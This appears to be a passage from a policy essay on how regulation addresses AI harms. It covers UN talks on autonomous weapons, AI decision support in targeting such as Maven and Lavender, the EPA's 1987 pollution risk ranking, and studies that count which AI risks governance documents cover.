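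In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell said he had tried and failed to persuade journalists to stop illustrating articles on autonomous weapons with pictures of the Terminator. He thought the pictures made people believe the weapons were science fiction, when some were already on sale. The campaigners' own phrase, "killer robot", was still appearing in headlines in 2026, including those of ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* and Euronews' *Countries to decide future of ‘killer robots’ at UN conference*. It is unclear how much such language affects opinion, since Young and Carpenter's experiment found no significant effect overall.

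*Slaughterbots* also touches on decision support. The salesman boasts that data can find an enemy "even by a hashtag", so in the film software lists the people to kill before any drone takes off. But viewers remember the drones, and the proposed treaty was about drones too.

### What the UN talks cover

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up the expert group, which works by consensus.

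The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), applies to weapon systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It would ban systems whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. For the rest, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on the types of target and the area and duration of an attack. It also calls on states to reduce automation bias, but only in the use of these weapons, and it doesn't mention decision support.

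The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Earlier that day, according to a machine-generated transcript from the United Nations, the chair said the definition covers any system that can choose and attack targets alone, whatever its designers intended. It does not cover a system if people have already chosen the specific target or group of targets. On that reading, the definition would probably apply to these four examples as follows.

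| Example | Who picks the specific target? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Software ranks buildings and an officer approves each strike | The officer | No |
| An officer picks a tank and a missile guides itself there | The officer | No |
| A drone attacks any enemy radar it finds in an area | The drone | Yes |
| Software that normally asks for approval controls an armed drone and could attack without it | The officer, or the software if nobody intervenes | Probably, because capability counts |

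The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Ireland called the exception for chosen targets a loophole. The longer a weapon flies after someone chooses its target, the less that person's judgment may fit what is on the ground. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complains that a few delegations had important paragraphs deleted at the last minute.

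The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked in 2023 for binding rules by 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on November 21 members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Members instead told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

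The UN General Assembly has passed non-binding resolutions covering both autonomous weapons and decision support. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons. Later that month it passed a resolution on military AI in general, which asked governments for their views on uses other than autonomous weapons. Those uses include decision support, which the draft rules don't cover.

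### Decision support in war

In April 2017, seven months before *Slaughterbots* came out, the Pentagon started Project Maven to have AI search drone video for people and vehicles. Thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on it in 2018, and Google let its contract lapse. Palantir, a data company, now supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of intelligence and helps officers select targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), about twenty people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq.

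The most disputed case in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) is Israel's use of such software in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told him that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said Lavender was a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence.

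The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one target every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't show that anyone rushed. A team of 100 officers working ten-hour shifts could have given each target about an hour of one officer's time. Investigators would need to know how many people checked the targets and what they saw.

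Nobody knows whether AI targeting systems have caused more civilian deaths than they have prevented. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy argued in its *General statement* (2024) to the UN expert group that recent wars clearly show that AI-enabled targeting does not reduce civilian casualties. Heavy casualties alone can't show this, because the same army might have killed more or fewer civilians without the software. These systems could save lives by helping officers choose targets accurately, but they could also lead an army to bomb more targets by finding them faster.

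### The school in Minab

An American strike in the war on Iran hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

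The explanations in the press may all be true, since a system that relies on old records can present a school as a military building, and a busy officer may believe it. But old records can also lead to such a strike without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after officials relied on outdated maps. To separate the effects of AI and old records at Minab, investigators would need the system's logs, the date of the information about the building, and the time each officer spent checking it.

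If a person did approve the target, a treaty based on the current draft would not have covered the strike, but existing law did. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and the Lieber Institute notes that under the Pentagon's manual, they should review the accuracy and reliability of their information. Decision support is therefore regulated, but it lacks specific rules, for example on how long a person must spend on a recommendation or what the software must show about its sources.

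### Did the killer robot image cause the gap?

Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) argues that the focus on autonomous weapons "has overshadowed" other military uses of AI. Legal scholars made a similar point in a submission to the UN published by the Asser Institute, as did the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024). Both attribute the narrow focus partly to the UN talks. This is a more modest explanation than Hollywood's influence, since an expert group with a mandate on autonomous weapons will mostly discuss those weapons.

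The talks began three years before *Slaughterbots* came out, so the film can't have set their scope. Blanchard and Bruun trace the talks to the growing use of drones for targeted killing and to fears that new technology would remove human oversight. The *Terminator* films and the phrase "killer robots" came before the talks and could have had some influence, but nobody has shown that they affected the mandate.

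The case doesn't count as misdirection either, because the campaigners set out to expose machines that kill without human approval, and the draft rules address those machines. There is also no binding rule yet. Campaigners have pushed for a broader definition, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2* warned that a narrow definition would leave a "massive regulatory gap", even among autonomous weapons.

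Governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have paid some attention to decision support. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on military AI that expressly included it, and dozens of countries later joined. The ICRC has argued that states should legally review any decision-support system that influences how they use weapons. Blanchard and Bruun say that interest in decision support grew mainly because of its reported use in Gaza and Ukraine, so real events seem to have drawn attention to it despite the killer robot image. But as of June 2025 they found no international forum dedicated to rules for it.

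Military interests better explain why neither kind of system has its own binding rules. Russia told the other members in September that autonomous weapons have big advantages. Turkey, a major exporter of drones, said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. In *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, Varella (2026) describes how the United States rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella connects this to American use of AI for targeting, though Pentagon policy has used the term human "judgment" rather than control since 2012.

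These governments have resisted a treaty on killer robots despite more than a decade of campaigning, so they would hardly have accepted strict rules on tools their armies use every day. But military interests don't fully explain the lack of a forum, because talks without a promise of binding rules would require very little of governments. The breadth of decision support is also a practical difficulty. It includes software for supplies and maintenance as well as targeting, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that adding all of it to the existing talks could make them too superficial to be useful. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) similarly argues that critics of military AI should specify which systems they mean, because different systems carry different risks.

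The killer robot image may also have made human approval look like a sufficient safeguard. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 fits this idea. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Amodei said that models like Claude were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also reportedly limited autonomous weapons. Both companies had reason to set these limits regardless of killer robot stories. But under Anthropic's rule, Claude could still help choose a thousand targets a day, as long as a person approved each one.

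## Which AI harms laws and policies cover

No binding rules specifically cover AI that helps officers choose targets, but one gap can't show whether governments generally regulate the wrong AI harms. To find out, researchers would have to rank the harms by size and compare the ranking with the rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once did this for pollution, and its experience helps in judging similar work on AI.

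### How the EPA ranked pollution

In 1986 the head of the EPA asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare all the problems the agency might work on. Richard Morgenstern, the agency's director of policy analysis, explained their method to a conference (Morgenstern 1987, *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*). They divided pollution into 31 problem areas, such as pesticide residues on food. Four groups ranked the areas by their risk of cancer, other illnesses, harm to ecosystems, and damage to things such as buildings and views. They counted only the risk that remained under existing controls, and ignored the cost of reducing it. They also left out whether people had chosen a risk or were familiar with it, although Slovic had found that such qualities strongly affect public fear.

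The EPA's effort on radon and hazardous waste did not match its own estimates of their risks. *Unfinished Business* (1987), an EPA report, ranked radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, joint first for cancer risk. It estimated that radon caused 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year, some of them in combination with smoking. Abandoned hazardous waste sites, which Congress had paid to clean up after Love Canal, ranked eighth, with just over 1,000 cancers. Sites still in use ranked thirteenth, probably with fewer than 100. Yet the EPA put a lot of effort into both kinds of waste site and little into radon. Polls at the time found that chemical waste was among the public's biggest environmental worries and indoor air pollution among its smallest. Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the estimated risks.

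The estimates were rough. The group extrapolated its figure for abandoned sites from 35 sites to about 25,000. It ranked workers' exposure to chemicals joint first with radon because workers might be exposed to more than 20,000 substances beyond the four it had studied, to which it could attribute only about 250 cancers a year. Morgenstern admitted that the project had relied more on judgment than anyone expected. Still, the EPA's outside science advisers reached much the same conclusion when they reviewed the work in 1990, according to *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO.

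A low ranking could also mean that regulation had worked. Morgenstern accepted this explanation for factory waste in rivers, where relaxing the controls might bring the danger back. He doubted it for hazardous waste, because the risks seemed low even where nobody had done much about them. Others took the findings further than he did, and LSU Law notes that the report became a "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protection.

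Chemical waste had the story of Love Canal, and radon had a good story too. In late 1984 a worker at a Pennsylvania nuclear power plant set off the plant's radiation detectors, and investigators traced the contamination to radon in his home. GAO reports that the incident brought the problem national attention. More than two years later, the EPA's staff still listed radon as a high risk that got little effort.

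The law explains the difference better. Congress had given the EPA detailed duties and a special fund for hazardous waste, but no clear authority over indoor air. Radon also occurs naturally, so homeowners had no company to blame. The story may have contributed to the radon law Congress passed in 1988, but that law took several years. Polls may also match government priorities partly because people see the government spending so much on waste sites and worry about them as a result.

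### A thousand documents about AI

No government has compared its spending on AI harms with their size. The nearest equivalent is a project by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which counts how many official documents address each risk. The documents come from AGORA, CSET's collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that deal directly with AI. In April, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced the latest results, which cover just over 1,000 documents.

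Reading all of these 24 times, once for each risk on MIT's list, would be difficult, so the researchers used a language model. According to CSET, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for an earlier pilot after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The pilot used a five-point scale. The April version uses three grades (no coverage, minimal and good) and has new instructions meant to make the model less overconfident. These details come from a blogger's summary of the update, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (learnbydoingwithsteven, 2026).

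The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists five risks that the largest number of documents cover:

- weaknesses in the security of AI systems
- failures of governance
- AI that is not capable or reliable enough for its task
- loss of privacy
- lack of transparency

It also lists the five that the fewest cover:

- the welfare and rights of AI systems, in case they can be harmed
- interactions among many AI systems, such as trading programs that set each other off
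- economic and cultural devaluation, meaning that human work and creativity lose their worth
- concentration of power in a few companies or governments
- environmental harm

Governance failure's high ranking is probably an error. The model tends to count a document as covering governance failure if it tells an agency to "manage risk", even though the document may not discuss how governance could fail. An earlier version of the results, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, told readers not to rely on this ranking at all. The low rankings are more credible, because a model that tends to overcount coverage is unlikely to miss it. But the method was tested on only six documents, and the researchers are still checking it.

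A bigger problem is that most of the documents are not laws in force. The MIT researchers describe the collection as mostly American proposals, largely from the federal government. According to the blogger's summary, 44 percent of the documents classed as binding law are in force, 43 percent are defunct and 12 percent are pending. Many of the defunct ones are presumably bills that expired when a session of Congress ended. Ten failed Senate bills on AI security would count as ten documents covering security, even though they protect nobody, while one strict law on another risk would count as a single document.

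AGORA also leaves out general laws that apply to AI. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI used ordinary consumer protection laws, and Ohio's rules on who pays for data centres' electricity needn't mention AI. Environmental harm and concentration of power therefore probably look less regulated in AGORA than they are, since utility regulators and competition authorities already have some power over them.

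The federal focus may also explain part of the ranking. In the pilot, public administration, scientific research and national security had the most coverage of any sectors, so many of the documents seem to be about the government's own use of AI. An agency that buys software wants it to work, to be secure and to keep records private, but has much less reason to write rules about how AI affects the value of human work.

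### Two smaller studies

In April 2026 Covi Franklin published *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a similar exercise that takes enforcement into account. Franklin scored 21 prominent laws, standards, declarations and company policies on 29 risks. A document got 0 if it ignored a risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it contained specific measures and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Risks to do with aligning and controlling AI averaged 1.04, the highest of any category, and economic risks averaged 0.30, the lowest. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight areas, only about 2 percent of the scores reached the top grade, almost all of them for European Union laws.

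Company policies scored higher than the EU's AI Act on control of AI, with 2.3 for Anthropic's safety policy and 1.3 for the Act. But Anthropic's policy scored only 0.3 on economic risks. Franklin argues that companies write rules about the dangers they must solve to keep selling AI, and leave out those they profit from, such as their own market dominance. That is plausible, though few people would expect a company's safety policy to cover unemployment anyway.

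Franklin's average exaggerates the problem in one respect, because one good law can be enough. If the AI Act scored 3 on a risk and the other twenty documents scored 0, the average would be 0.14, even though the Act binds companies across the EU. The scores are also one person's judgments, though Franklin published the reasons for them. But the low economic score agrees with the MIT and Georgetown results, which came from a different method and a much larger set of documents.

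In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) looked at an earlier stage of lawmaking. They found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI. Of these, 18 had published reports, which they analysed and compared with the MIT list of risks. In every sector, the reports gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, and their discussion of risks was often brief and vague. They also tended to treat each risk as a separate technical fault, whereas researchers stress how the technology interacts with the people and institutions that use it.

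The researchers study how people interact with computers, so they may have expected more on that subject than a legislature needs. The reports also aren't laws, and states had passed more than 131 AI laws by 2024, up from one in 2016. But the reports are evidence against the idea that frightening stories dominate state officials' thinking about AI, because the committees should then have written more about dangers than benefits.

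### How serious are the risks with little coverage?

It would be reasonable for few documents to cover a risk if the risk were small. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the same 24 risks, which allows a rough version of the EPA's comparison. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts estimated how much harm each risk would do over five years, then saw each other's anonymous answers and could revise their own. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy.

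On average, the experts gave concentration of power an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as they were. With practical, affordable precautions the figure fell to 11 percent, and for environmental harm it was 12 percent. Only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 percent with precautions, and these two are also among the five with the least coverage. The other three were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment. (Cyberattacks here means attacks carried out with AI. The well-covered security risk is mostly about attacks on AI systems, so laws may deal with one and neglect the other.)

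These percentages are probably too high. Many of the experts volunteered, each rated only risks in their own field, and specialists usually give higher odds of disaster than people with a good record in forecasting. The $100 billion threshold is also much easier to reach than a million deaths. The order of the risks is more useful than the percentages, except for where it places AI welfare. The scale did not cover harm to AI systems themselves, so Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the low ratings for that risk.

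Stories may influence experts too. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts in their survey to name their three biggest concerns, overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by estimated severity. This category includes emotional dependence on chatbots, and the survey began within weeks of the Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience could explain such differences, though the experts may also have cared about things the severity scale didn't measure.

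### Do stories explain the gaps?

If lawmakers chose which AI risks to take up based on stories, risks with many vivid stories would appear in many documents. The table is a rough check of this for seven risks from the top and bottom of the MIT and Georgetown ranking.

| Risk | Stories about it | Documents | As expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | *WarGames*; frequent news of hacking | Many | Yes |
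| Lack of transparency | Few | Many | No |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% of AI articles in the news study | Few | Yes |
| Interactions among AI systems | Very few | Few | Yes |
| Devaluation of human work | Job losses are a staple of AI news | Few | No |
| Concentration of power | Many dystopian novels and films | Few | No |
| Welfare of AI systems | A century of mistreated robots in fiction | Few | No |

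Three of the seven subjects fit this explanation, so stories explain the pattern of coverage poorly, although someone else might sort the stories differently. AI welfare is the clearest exception, because hardly any of the documents cover it despite its long history in fiction. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, about artificial workers who revolt against their makers, and films such as *Blade Runner* (1982) have since portrayed artificial people sympathetically. Transparency is an exception in the other direction, since it gets more coverage than stories would predict, with no popular film about inadequate documentation.

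Environmental harm fits the pattern only if the news study is still a fair measure, since most protests against data centres came after it. Lawmakers may also take time to respond to the protests.

Stories seem to matter more for narrower laws. The laws on companion chatbots and fake sexual images followed reports about particular teenagers, a pattern that can easily be hidden in a count of a thousand documents sorted into 24 broad categories. A story may have little effect on whether legislatures deal with privacy but still strongly influence which privacy bill passes this year.

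### Existing law, lobbying and proof

Governments had agencies and laws for security and privacy long before ChatGPT, so officials could extend these to AI. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* makes this point about security, citing a 2026 executive order that set up early government access to advanced models if developers agreed. The order came amid concern that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. Franklin's scores and the EPA's experience with radon are consistent with this pattern. Kingdon would expect it, since an agency with a mandate is also likely to have a policy already drafted.

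An old story can still influence how institutions handle AI risks. After the film *WarGames*, the National Bureau of Standards took over standards for unclassified federal computers. The bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which in 2023 published a widely used framework for managing AI risks. But the bureau had been setting encryption standards since the 1970s, so it might well have taken on AI without the film.

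Lobbying explains how strict the rules are better than it explains which subjects get attention. Companies usually lobby against existing bills. AGORA includes failed bills, so if lobbyists had killed bills on concentration of power, those bills should still appear in the count. Legislators may not propose bills they expect to lose, but risks from interactions between AI systems are also among the least covered, and no industry has an obvious reason to oppose research into them. Lobbying better explains why California's chatbot bill kept its crisis protocol but lost its ban on addictive rewards.

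Laws are also more likely to cover harms that can be proved. Server logs can show that a database was stolen, and a company can test whether a model resists an attack. A decline in the value of human creativity has no clear date, and it is hard to say who was responsible. TechTarget notes that such harms seldom have one cause or one owner. For AI welfare, researchers have no agreed test of whether a system can be harmed. Environmental harm is easier to prove, because electricity and water meters measure much of it. The better explanation for its limited coverage is that the relevant rules come from states, towns and utility regulators, so they don't appear in a mostly federal collection.

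Of these explanations, fit with existing institutions accounts for the most. It explains why security, privacy and transparency rank at the top, and why most of the lowest-ranked risks are at the bottom. It is also the easiest explanation to apply to any result after the fact, because almost every existing rule had some agency ready to write it.

### From low coverage to proof of neglect

A short list of documents about a harm doesn't prove that the harm is neglected. Researchers would need a list of the rules in force, including general ones, with the number of inspectors and the fines collected, to show that binding rules are missing. They would also need measurements that don't come from news reports or from asking worried specialists to show that the harm is real.

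Data centres would be a good place to start. In Virginia, for example, researchers could compare each site's electricity and water use with the limits in its permits, then identify the damage that no permit or electricity tariff controls. If there were a lot of uncontrolled damage, they could fairly call it neglected. Concentration of power would take longer to study because they would have to examine competition cases and market shares in several countries. AI welfare can't count as a neglected harm yet, however few documents mention it, because nobody has shown that current systems can be harmed.

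Even proof that a risk is neglected wouldn't show that a new rule is worth having. The EPA's staff never compared the cost of reducing radon with the cost of cleaning up waste. Morgenstern suspected that the first money spent on a large, ignored problem does more good than extra money for a well-funded one, but he acknowledged that the agency hadn't done the analysis to support this.

AGORA could help researchers test whether stories cause the gaps. They could record when each bill first appeared, including bills that failed, and compare those dates with the dates of prominent stories about the same risk. If stories prompt legislation, bills on companion chatbots should cluster after October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. If transparency bills appeared at a steady rate regardless of the news, that would suggest officials were following their own agenda.
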